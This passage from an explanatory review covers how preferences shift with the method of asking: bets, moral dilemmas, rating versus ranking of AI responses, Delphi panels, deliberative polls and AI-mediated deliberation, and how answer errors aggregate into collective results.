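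The 4-point shift was larger than the overall preference for government, which averaged only about 3 points over the three positions. These figures imply a preference of less than one point in the first block people saw. A survey that had stopped after that block might have reported that the public didn't mind whether government or industry was in charge.

The layout had a larger effect. People chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%, a gap almost as large as the one between safety and innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg could ignore this when comparing types of proposal, because each type appeared equally often in both positions. Safety's lead over innovation would have looked about twice as large if the safety proposal had always come first, and would have almost disappeared if it had always come second.

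## Do choosing, rating and ranking reveal the same preferences?

People tend to favour the same option whether they choose between two options or rate them side by side. They often favour a different one when they have to name a number, such as a price, or when they see each option alone. Psychologists call it a preference reversal when two equivalent ways of asking put different options ahead. Ranking works much like a series of choices, so most findings about choosing should apply to it too.

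### The safe bet and the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Either bet would pay about $3.95 on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time.

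The students described their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic also calculated that no rate of careless mistakes could produce such a lopsided pattern if people had the same preference in both tasks.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that a flaw in the experiments caused the reversals, and in 1979 they published their own experiments designed to eliminate them. Students with nothing at stake might not bother to think, so some played for real money. The words "selling price" might prompt people to haggle, so some instead named the amount of cash worth exactly as much to them as the bet. People could also say that they didn't care which bet they played. The reversals persisted despite these changes. Students who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time when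 playing for nothing and 70% of the time when playing for money.

### Why prices and choices disagree

One explanation, called compatibility, is that people give more weight to whatever is in the same units as their answer, so dollar amounts count for more when they set a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, but not far enough. Someone who makes only 80% of the adjustment needed to reach the average payout would price the long shot at $6.35, because they started from $16, and the safe bet at $3.96, because they started from $4, which is already close to its average payout. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the amount people could win affected only the prices they set, and the amount they could lose affected only their choices.

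Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic proposed another explanation, prominence, in 1988. They suggested that people who must choose tend to pick the option that is better on the most important attribute, which is an easy choice to justify. In one of their problems, 600 people a year die in traffic accidents. One safety programme would cut deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and another would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good, a task called matching. Hardly any gave a figure that implied they would pay the extra $43 million to save 70 more lives.

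A third possibility is that people's preferences are intransitive, meaning they go round in a circle. Suppose someone would rather play the safe bet than the long shot, but prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4. If both prices are honest, this person prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. They would have no consistent ranking for any procedure to find. Braga (2003) points out in *Preference Reversal* that either intransitive preferences or a failure of procedure invariance would be a serious problem for the traditional theory of rational choice.

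Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested why people choose a safer bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Their participants also chose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash, and the researchers looked at reversals where that sum fell between the person's two prices. About 10% of these reversals came from circular preferences. In about 84%, people overpriced the long shot, asking for more than the cash sum but taking the cash when they could have either. Tversky and colleagues also predicted and found a similar reversal where no chance was involved. People often chose a smaller payment that came sooner but put a higher price on a larger one that came later.

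This is strong evidence that pricing was the main problem, but it doesn't show that compatibility is the whole explanation. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found results that a change in weights couldn't explain, and argued that people combine the same information in different ways. Suppose someone scores the safe bet 9 for its odds and 3 for its prize, and the long shot 4 and 7. The safe bet wins by 12 to 11 if they add the scores, but the long shot wins by 28 to 27 if they multiply them. Mellers and colleagues found that, under some conditions, people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness fitted addition, while their prices fitted multiplication.

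### Judging options together or apart

In the betting experiments, people chose between bets side by side but priced them one at a time. That difference doesn't seem to matter much for bets, since *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* found that reversals were no less common when people could compare the bets more easily while evaluating them. For other kinds of options, switching between joint and separate evaluation can reverse preferences even when the response format stays the same.

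People can prefer one option when they judge each separately and another when they compare them. Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Hsee argued that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Most people can tell that a torn cover is bad but not whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

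Another of Hsee's problems involved two programmers applying for a job, one with better grades and the other with more experience of an obscure programming language. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a recent replication, found that the two candidates' ratings differed by 0.47 standard deviations when people saw only one of them and by 0.05 when people saw both, so the gap nearly disappeared but did not reverse. Hsee had found a reversal on this problem, but it was not statistically significant.

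Moral judgments can change in the same way. Barak-Corren and colleagues (2016) studied the switch and push versions of the trolley problem. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing someone into its path, which fits a principle that harm is worse when it is intended than when it is a side effect. But when people considered both cases together, they abandoned that principle. Some chose to act in both cases because acting saves more lives, and others refused to act in either.

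### Killing one person to save five or a hundred

Landy, Lemli and colleagues tested both kinds of reversal on moral questions in six studies with 719 people (*Moral preference reversals*, 2024). In one story of each pair, someone kills a person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save a few others. In the other, someone kills a person directly and with horrifying violence, but saves many more.

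An earlier conference poster, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023), *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives detailed results for a slightly different set of five studies. In the first, 305 people rated how right or wrong the killings were in six pairs of stories. The indirect killing saved 5 people and the direct one saved 100. People who saw only one version gave the direct killing an average of 0.13 and the indirect one 1.32, where a higher score means more right. People who saw both versions together gave the direct killing 0.59 and the indirect one 0.50. The order reversed, but the 0.09 difference is tiny compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was nearly 3. As with the programmers, the evidence that a clear gap disappeared is firmer than the evidence that the order reversed.

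Separate ratings from different people are also hard to compare. In 1999 Michael Birnbaum had one group rate how large the number 9 is and another group rate 221, and 9 was rated larger. People probably compared 9 with other single-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Someone who reads only about horrifying killings may likewise compare those killings with each other. The published version of the work partly answers this objection, because the same reversal appeared when each person judged the stories both separately and together.

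The other studies on the poster compared response formats. In the matching task, people filled in how many lives one killing would have to save to be as right as the other. If someone answered that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as an indirect one that saved 5, the researchers inferred that this person would favour the direct killing when it saved 100.

| Formats compared | People | How often answers favoured the direct killing | Effect size (*d*) |
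|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, or naming the fewest lives that would justify it | 100 | 4.0 or 5.6 of 6 stories (saving 50) | 0.96 |
| Choice or matching | 97 | 60% or 92% (saving 100) | 1.26 |
| Rating or matching | 93 | 53% or 93% (saving 100) | 1.45 |
| Choice/rating and matching, same people two weeks apart | 134 | 53% and 86% (saving 100) | 0.81 |

The effect size is the gap between the two formats in standard deviations, and all four gaps are large. In the last study, choosing and rating gave almost identical results, at 54% and 52%. Compatibility explains this pattern well, because matching was the only format that required an answer in lives and the only one that gave the number of lives so much extra weight. If people had been looking for an easy way to choose, their ratings should have been closer to the matching results.

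A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that matching doesn't let everyone give their real answer. Someone who thinks that no number of lives could justify a brutal killing can say so in a choice or a rating. Matching requires them to write a number, and any number they write will be untruthful and will count as a willingness to trade.

In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) used a question on which fewer people are likely to hold such absolute views. They described programmes for treating a fictitious cancer, some with better survival rates and others that spared patients a painful symptom. People favoured better survival 85% of the time when matching and 60% when choosing or rating. Choice and rating again did not differ significantly. These figures exclude 102 of the 251 people who signed up, who failed a question in which one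 programme was better in every way. So many failures make the size of the effect uncertain, but in a second study the researchers also looked for the reversal within the same people, two weeks apart.

Lemli and Landy say most research finds little difference between choosing and rating, and suggest the exceptions may arise because people usually choose between options side by side but rate them one at a time. They also admit it is unclear whether survival or suffering is the more prominent attribute in their problem. That makes prominence hard to test, because a researcher can decide afterwards which attribute mattered most.

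Much of the evidence on moral judgments comes from this one group, which has since reported reversals in judgments of how much punishment negligent people deserve (Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues, *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, 2026). But Lemli and Landy also describe separate work by Arvid Erlandsson on which groups of patients to help. People who saw the aid programmes one at a time largely ignored how many patients each would save, while people who compared them side by side gave that number a lot of weight.

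### Ratings and rankings of AI responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early comparison of ratings and rankings. People scored individual responses from 1 to 7, and separately picked the better response in each pair or called the two equal. The two formats led to different verdicts for about 60% of the 500 pairs.

The conflict was less serious than that figure suggests, because the formats favoured opposite responses in only 14% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a preference, which is easy to explain since two good responses can both score 6.

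Differences between people could also explain most of the disagreement, since different people seem to have done the rating and the ranking. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth person's ranking agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. By the same method, I calculate that the ratings agreed with the rankings 63% of the time. Switching formats therefore added no obvious disagreement beyond what existed between people using the same format. A better test would have the same people use each format twice. Even then, we shouldn't expect perfect agreement, because *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people don't always repeat their own choices in the same format.

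Bansal and colleagues also found that the format could affect which AI model looked better. They trained one scoring system on an AI judge's ratings and another on its rankings, then had each pick the best of 64 candidate responses. When people compared the picks with another model's responses, training on rankings improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for rankings and 5.0 for ratings. The test used 553 prompts, so the difference between 4.3 and 5.0 could easily be chance, but the advantage of training on rankings showed up only when people compared responses directly.

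More recent work gives reasons to prefer each format. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts agreed more about aesthetic quality when they compared items in pairs than when they scored them. One expert gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time and another 81%, so the same score could mean different things from different experts. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, warns that judges are more prone to favour a response for its position or length when they compare responses than when they score them. Their comparisons can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

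*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) proposes combining comparisons with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which can be cheaper to collect. Its method assumes that each item has a single underlying value that determines both kinds of answer. The experiments on bets and killings show that this assumption can fail, though mainly when one format is a price or a matching task. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) released 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of AI responses to open-ended prompts, which other researchers could use to check how well the assumption holds.

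Comparisons also don't show how much better one response is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error and another that gives slightly better answers to two trivial prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but most people would rather have the first. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, their paper, proves that no training method can always find the preferred model from comparisons alone. To address this, they asked five people how much they would pay to upgrade from one response to another, which took only about 6% to 10% longer than choosing.

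Asking for prices solves one problem but may bring back another, because most of the reversals in the betting experiments came from prices. AI responses contain no prize money to draw people's attention, so that distortion may not arise. But people have no usual price for a better paragraph, and an irrelevant number can sway people who are unsure of a price. Whitfill and Slocum report that training on prices gave much better predictions of new prices than training on choices did. This doesn't show that the prices reflect what people want, because we would expect data in one format to predict more data in that format.

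### Practice without a market

Plott's later theory of discovered preferences implies that reversals should fade with practice, feedback and something at stake. Money alone has not been enough to make them fade. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated their experiment in a Las Vegas casino with patrons who were used to gambling, and still found reversals.

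Feedback from trading reduces preference reversals more effectively. A trader can exploit someone who prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4 but would rather play the safe bet. The trader sells them the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys that back for $4, leaving them $2 poorer and without a bet. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made such trades with people for real money, and the reversals largely disappeared within a few rounds. James Cox and David Grether reported in 1996 that the usual pattern of reversals also faded over repeated auctions.

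However, people in these markets may have been partly learning what others would pay rather than discovering their own preferences. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions moved towards the prices people had seen in earlier rounds.

People can notice conflicts between their moral judgments even without feedback from a market. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested whether people become more consistent when they get a second chance. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases, then judged them again. At first, 62% of the paired answers were inconsistent. The average person's inconsistency fell by 23% when the cases appeared separately the second time, and by 38% when each pair appeared together. It fell by 48% when people also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent, but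 the difference from 38% was not statistically significant. Many contradictions remained, including some that people had openly acknowledged.

So people can correct themselves on moral questions even without a market. But becoming consistent doesn't show that they have discovered a value they already held. Two people who accept flipping the switch but reject pushing someone can both resolve the conflict, one by accepting both acts and the other by rejecting both. To test whether people are discovering their values, researchers could randomly vary which case comes first, let people reconsider, and see whether the groups end up with the same verdicts.

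Some people may also have good reason not to resolve a conflict between their answers. After their experiment with real payoffs, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 people who had reversed their preferences and pressed them to change their answers. Six soon gave in, and three more did so after hearing how a trader could exploit them. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they really felt, although sticking to those answers about bets could cost them money. In moral cases, a person who refuses to change their answers may have noticed a difference between the cases that the researcher thinks is irrelevant.

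## What do rounds of feedback and discussion do to answers?

People's answers often change when they see what others think or discuss a question, and sometimes the majority changes sides. Some procedures rely on this by asking the same people the same questions at least twice, with feedback or discussion in between, and treating the last answers as the result. It is fairly easy to show that these answers differ from the first ones, but much harder to show that they are better.

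### The Delphi method

The American research institute RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect experts' forecasts without putting the experts in a room together, where junior people might defer to senior ones. Organisers also use it for questions of value. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many extra years of life for one patient should outweigh another patient's elderly dependent. A Delphi would go roughly like this:

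1. Thirty transplant doctors answer the question privately.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary without names. The median answer is 10 years, and the middle half of the answers run from 6 to 15. The summary also lists the doctors' reasons.
3. The doctors answer again. Someone who first said 25 can move closer to the others, or stay at 25 and explain why.
4. The organiser repeats steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies.

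The simplest stopping rules set the number of rounds in advance, or end the process once a certain share of the panel agrees, such as 75%. In 1979 Jarir Dajani, Michael Sincoff and Wayne Talley objected to using agreement this way. They argued that an organiser should first check whether the group's answers have stopped changing, using a chi-square test to compare the spread of answers in successive rounds, and only then measure how much the group agrees. The stable result might be a consensus, a majority, an even split or no pattern at all. If 15 doctors think dependents should count and 15 think they shouldn't, round after round, the organiser has no reason to continue.

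A group's agreement can also be unstable. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* reports the answers to one statement in a Delphi study with about a dozen participants. The share choosing "agree" was 55% in the first round, 100% in the second and 67% in the third. An organiser who ended the study at the first sign of consensus would have stopped after round two and reported unanimous agreement.

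Another rule, proposed in 1975, is to add up the changes in the share choosing each answer and halve the total. The group counts as stable if the result is under 15%. Here the result is 45% between the first two rounds and 33% between the last two. But it is 12% between the first round and the third, so the group ended up close to where it had started.

Kalaian and Kasim, in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, also want statistical evidence that answers are stable before a Delphi survey ends. Such evidence is weak when the panel is small, because a test on a dozen people will miss all but the largest changes. The test will also miss people switching in opposite directions, because their changes cancel out.

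### Moving towards the average

RAND tested its method in 1968 on factual questions whose answers researchers could look up. Norman Dalkey reported that anonymous feedback improved the accuracy of group estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to reduce it.

Later experiments were less encouraging. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts about Switzerland five times. When students could see each other's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group was hardly any more accurate. Feedback helps if the people who know least revise their answers most, because the average moves towards the people who know more. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues found this pattern in networks where nobody was more central than anyone else.

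People will also move towards a false group average. In 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant described a Delphi on the goals of a university's school of education. Participants gave one goal a low rating, but the organisers told them that the group had rated it highly. In the next round, they rated it well above average.

Nobody can look up how many years of life a dependent is worth, so the hospital can't check whether its doctors' answers improved. The doctors who give way may be the least sure of themselves or the most polite, and neither is a reason to give their first answers less weight.

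### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. It starts with an ordinary survey of a random sample. The participants then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee whose members hold differing views has checked for balance. They usually meet for a weekend, discuss the proposals in small groups with a neutral moderator, and question panels of experts who disagree. They don't vote or try to reach a consensus. At the end, everyone privately answers the original questionnaire again.

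*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times but had no briefing or organised discussion.

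Some opinions changed a great deal. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Republican support for DACA, a programme that protects people brought to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

The two parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply. Both parties became less willing to cut refugee numbers, but Republicans shifted more, so the gap narrowed. Opposition among Democrats rose from 58% to 75%. On the Green New Deal, a plan for public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the gap grew slightly.

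People with the strongest views changed too. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal 10 out of 10 gave it an average of 6.5 afterwards. Some of this drop would have happened without discussion, because people who give a 10 can only move down, and some of them gave it by chance. But nearly all the changes on immigration were still statistically significant when the researchers compared them with changes in the control group.

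### Ten months later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues questioned the same people again in July 2020. They combined the answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows participants' average scores.

| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
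| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the large shifts had faded, although opinions on health care barely moved back. About a third of the overall change remained, and even that seems to disappear when compared with the control group's change over the same period.

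The fading has at least two possible explanations. The weekend may have taught people something that a bitter election campaign then drove out. Or it may have brought different considerations to mind for a few days, as Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers would predict. Fishkin and colleagues don't think the fading undermines a deliberative poll as a consultation, because its aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh.

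Fishkin and colleagues also found that by October 2020, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6% of the control group. They attribute this difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing.

However, the two groups had differed before anyone went to Dallas. The control group was 0.33 points more conservative, which is more than the weekend moved the participants' overall score. To allow for such differences, the researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their characteristics and opinions in 2019. The model predicted most participants' votes well but underestimated support for Biden among those with middling scores. So the weekend may have changed some votes, but probably far fewer than the 15-point gap suggests.

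### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion may make people's answers easier to combine, even if it doesn't bring them to the same answer. Some sets of answers are hard to combine. Suppose a third of a town ranks its energy options coal, gas, wind. Another third ranks them gas, wind, coal, and the last third ranks them wind, coal, gas. Two thirds prefer coal to gas, two thirds prefer gas to wind, and two thirds prefer wind to coal. Whichever option the town picks, most people would prefer the same alternative.

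This can't happen if people's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be put in one order, the same for everyone, so that each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. One such order is coal, gas, wind, from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. Someone who ranks wind first, gas second and coal last fits this order, and so does someone who ranks gas first, coal second and wind last. Someone who ranks wind first, coal second and gas last does not, because gas is closer to wind than coal is. If everyone fits the order and the number of voters is odd, we can line voters up by their favourites, and the middle voter's favourite will beat every other option in a head-to-head vote.

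List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion brings preferences closer to this pattern. They measured closeness as the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single order of the options. Even random rankings score at least two thirds when there are three options and nobody is indifferent between them, and at least a third when there are four.

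Across 13 issues in nine deliberative polls, this share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, and did not rise on average on the three that people had already heard a lot about. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their tax revenue.

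Growing agreement on a first choice doesn't explain this. By the researchers' measure, such agreement rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. In one Texas poll on electricity, 69% of those with a recorded first choice favoured wind and solar power before the discussion. Afterwards, 51% favoured conservation and 29% wind and solar. First choices had become more divided, yet the share of people whose rankings fitted a single order rose from 41% to 56%.

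Part of that increase may come from people forming a preference for the first time. Of the 232 participants in the Texas poll, 149 had a recorded first choice beforehand and 224 had one afterwards. Someone without a single favourite can't have single-peaked preferences, so the measure could rise simply because more people had a favourite.

List and colleagues found some evidence that learning was involved. Participants' scores on factual questions rose by 22 points out of 100 on average. Among people who finished with high scores, the share whose rankings fitted one order rose by 15 percentage points, compared with 5 among the rest. The researchers think this suggests that people weren't just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. But the people who learned the most may also have been the quickest to adopt the briefing's way of arranging the options, in which case some of the shared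 order came from the organisers.

### The Habermas Machine

Public consultation can be slow. Replacing the US rules for allocating kidneys took 20 years of consultation, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a much faster procedure, in which an AI system mediates between people who never speak to each other. They called the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

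Groups of about five people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes writing down their opinion. One AI model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then held a simulated election and showed people the leading statements, which they ranked themselves. They wrote criticisms of the winner, then ranked the revised statements the system produced. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

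People preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of comparisons. To test whether they preferred it just because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another experiment in which the AI system did not use some of the criticisms people had written. People ranked statements higher when the system had used their criticisms. They also preferred the system's first drafts to those of human mediators, by 56% to 44%, though the mediators were ordinary participants with a little training.

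The researchers asked people for their own position before and after the session. They measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the shares of the group on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20. The average rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person switching to the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When asked directly, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60%.

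Tessler and colleagues considered whether people were just conforming. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and agreement did not increase. People were also no more likely to move towards the majority when more of the AI's statements leaned that way, so it is unlikely that they shifted merely because they had read more text on one side.

It doesn't rule out conformity, though. The comparison group read several separate opinions, while the other groups read a single statement presented as the group's view. Delphi participants moved towards a summary even when it was false, so a group statement might have a similar effect. Researchers could test this by showing some groups a statement written for a group with different views.

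A more representative sample of 200 people also used the system to discuss nine issues over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The participants had no briefing or expert panels, so any new facts or arguments came from each other or from the AI's statements.

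### Deliberation about AI

Meta has used deliberative polls to consult the public about its AI products. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in an October 2023 forum on how chatbots should behave. They answered the same questions before and after the forum.

Sumability's *Meta Pioneers Innovative Public Forums to Democratize AI Governance*, a summary of Meta's own account, reports that the largest change in participants' views was 20.5%, that they became more positive about AI, and that they accepted human-like chatbots as long as users are told what they are talking to. The largest of many changes is a poor guide to the typical one, and chance tends to exaggerate it. The full report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) compares participants' changes with those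 of a control group, which gives a better estimate of the forum's own effect.

A control group can't show whether a different briefing would have produced a different result. This matters when the organiser has a commercial interest in the subject. Stanford's lab worked with Meta on the forum, but Meta sells chatbots and helped decide what the public should discuss.

A newer forum has the same problem. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that 503 people in India and the United States deliberated in November 2025 about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Microsoft, PayPal and other companies also took part. One of the two guiding questions was where users see the most value in AI agents, which is reasonable for a company to ask but assumes that agents are valuable.

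### Better reasons or outside influence?

Fishkin and colleagues argue that people in deliberative polls change their minds because they finally hear good arguments from the other side. An experiment in New Haven supports the view that discussion itself matters. Half the participants discussed the airport before tax sharing, and the other half did the reverse. Rankings on tax sharing came to fit a single order mostly around the time each half discussed it, so the change didn't come mainly from reading the briefing at home.

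Discussion could still change answers through social pressure. In 2007 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie described an experiment in Colorado in which small groups of people with similar politics discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Liberal groups became more liberal and conservative groups more conservative, even in the answers people gave privately afterwards. People in such groups hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they may also want to match the views of others in the group.

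Deliberative polls try to prevent this by assigning people to groups at random, supplying arguments for both sides and keeping the final answers confidential. This seems to work fairly well. In 2022 Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls and found that small groups did not routinely become more uniform or more extreme. But confidentiality only removes the pressure to say what others want to hear, so people can still be swayed by whoever in the group is most likeable or confident.

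The choice of briefing material is harder to dismiss. In America in One Room, opinions moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other subjects, so the organisers can't simply have favoured one party. But they could have unintentionally made a stronger case on some proposals than on others. An advisory committee can catch obvious bias, but its members may all overlook the same argument. Researchers could test this directly by giving randomly chosen groups different briefings, each approved as balanced, and comparing the results.

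A large change in people's answers is weak evidence of improvement, because one-sided persuasion can also have large effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a chatbot openly argued against people's views on an economic policy. A single conversation moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. That is close to some of the shifts in Dallas. When a chatbot slipped its arguments into ordinary conversations over eight weeks, the effect was about a tenth as large.

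Researchers can also judge the discussion instead of the answers. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), some people reflected on their views with a neutral chatbot before joining a group discussion. Across 391 groups, discussions that followed this exercise scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of discussion quality, which seems to reflect better justified arguments and more respect for opposing ones. Good discussion is a reason to trust the answers more, but people can argue well and politely even when the briefing they were given is misleading.

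Dropout probably explains little of the change in America in One Room. Only three people left before the end of the weekend, and 491 of the 523 who finished answered the questions again ten months later. Who agreed to come is a bigger concern. The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among participants than in the control group. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may also be unusually open to changing their minds, so the views of the rest of the public might have changed less.

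## When do unstable answers change the collective result?

A large group's result can stay the same while many of its members change their answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The result is less reliable when people's errors tend to go in the same direction, when the vote is close or when only a few people answer. It can also depend on how the answers are combined, even if no one changes their answer.

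### Errors that cancel

The best-known case for trusting the collective result comes from the political scientists Page and Shapiro, in *The Rational Public* (1992). They accepted that individuals' answers fluctuate, but argued that random errors and passing changes of mind largely cancel out when the answers are combined. In an earlier paper, *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (1988), they had compared results for 1,128 policy questions that pollsters asked Americans more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of the questions, the result changed by less than 6 percentage points, the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from sampling error.

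People flipping coins would also produce steady totals. Page and Shapiro replied that coin flips would split the answers to every question evenly, whereas real results are often lopsided and differ between policies in ways that make sense.

For errors to cancel, they must be independent, so that one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. They must also be equally likely in both directions. Suppose 60% of a large group truly favour A, and everyone has a 15% chance of reporting the opposite of what they think. A keeps 85% of its own supporters (51% of the group) and gains 15% of B's (6%), so 57% say A. More generally, if a share *p* favours A, A's supporters misreport with probability *a* and B's with probability *b*, then:

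share who say A = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

A's lead has shrunk from 20 points to 14 because A has more supporters who can misreport their view. But as long as both sides misreport at the same rate, and less than half the time, errors alone won't reverse the majority in a large group.

Now suppose A's supporters misreport 25% of the time and B's only 5%, perhaps because A is the more embarrassing view. Then 45% of the group support A and say so, and another 2% support B but say A. Only 47% say A, so the majority appears to favor B. A retest would hardly reveal the difference between the two cases. If each person's errors are independent from one occasion to the next, 25.5% of people would change their answer in the first case and 26.3% in the second.

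This arithmetic applies only if each person has a true preference that they might misreport. If people form their preferences when asked, there may be no true 60% to recover. A large group will still average out whatever happened to be on each person's mind, but the total will be a measure of what people say under that particular procedure.

Page and Shapiro also appealed to Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority will be right about 98% of the time. But the theorem applies only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect, as the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* explains. A survey can be right or wrong about whether most people favour option A, but being right about that doesn't make A the right choice.

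### Errors that lean one way

Quadrupling the size of a sample halves the random error in its result, but doesn't reduce a framing effect when everyone is asked the question in the same way. Suppose 52% of a country would favour A with one wording and 46% with an equivalent wording. A poll of 100 people that uses the second wording has about an 18% chance of finding a majority for A. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 0.5%. The larger poll measures the answer to the second wording more accurately, but it can't show that the first wording would have produced a majority for A.

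Even a weak shared influence limits how much a larger sample can reduce error. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* answers are only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.02, 1,000 answers are as informative as about 48 independent ones, and no sample, however large, is as informative as more than 50.

A biased question can also give the same biased result every time. Druckman and Leeper (2011), in *Is Public Opinion Stable?*, discuss the Patriot Act, which gave US authorities more power to monitor communications after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In experiments, average support differed widely depending on whether the question mentioned confidential phone and email records or the prevention of terrorist attacks. Yet polls found that public support barely changed over several years. Pollsters who track opinion usually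 repeat the same question, so the wording pushes the result the same way each time. As Druckman and Leeper note, a bias of this kind makes answers look unstable only if someone changes the question. (The two versions also gave people different information, so the gap between them isn't purely a framing effect.)

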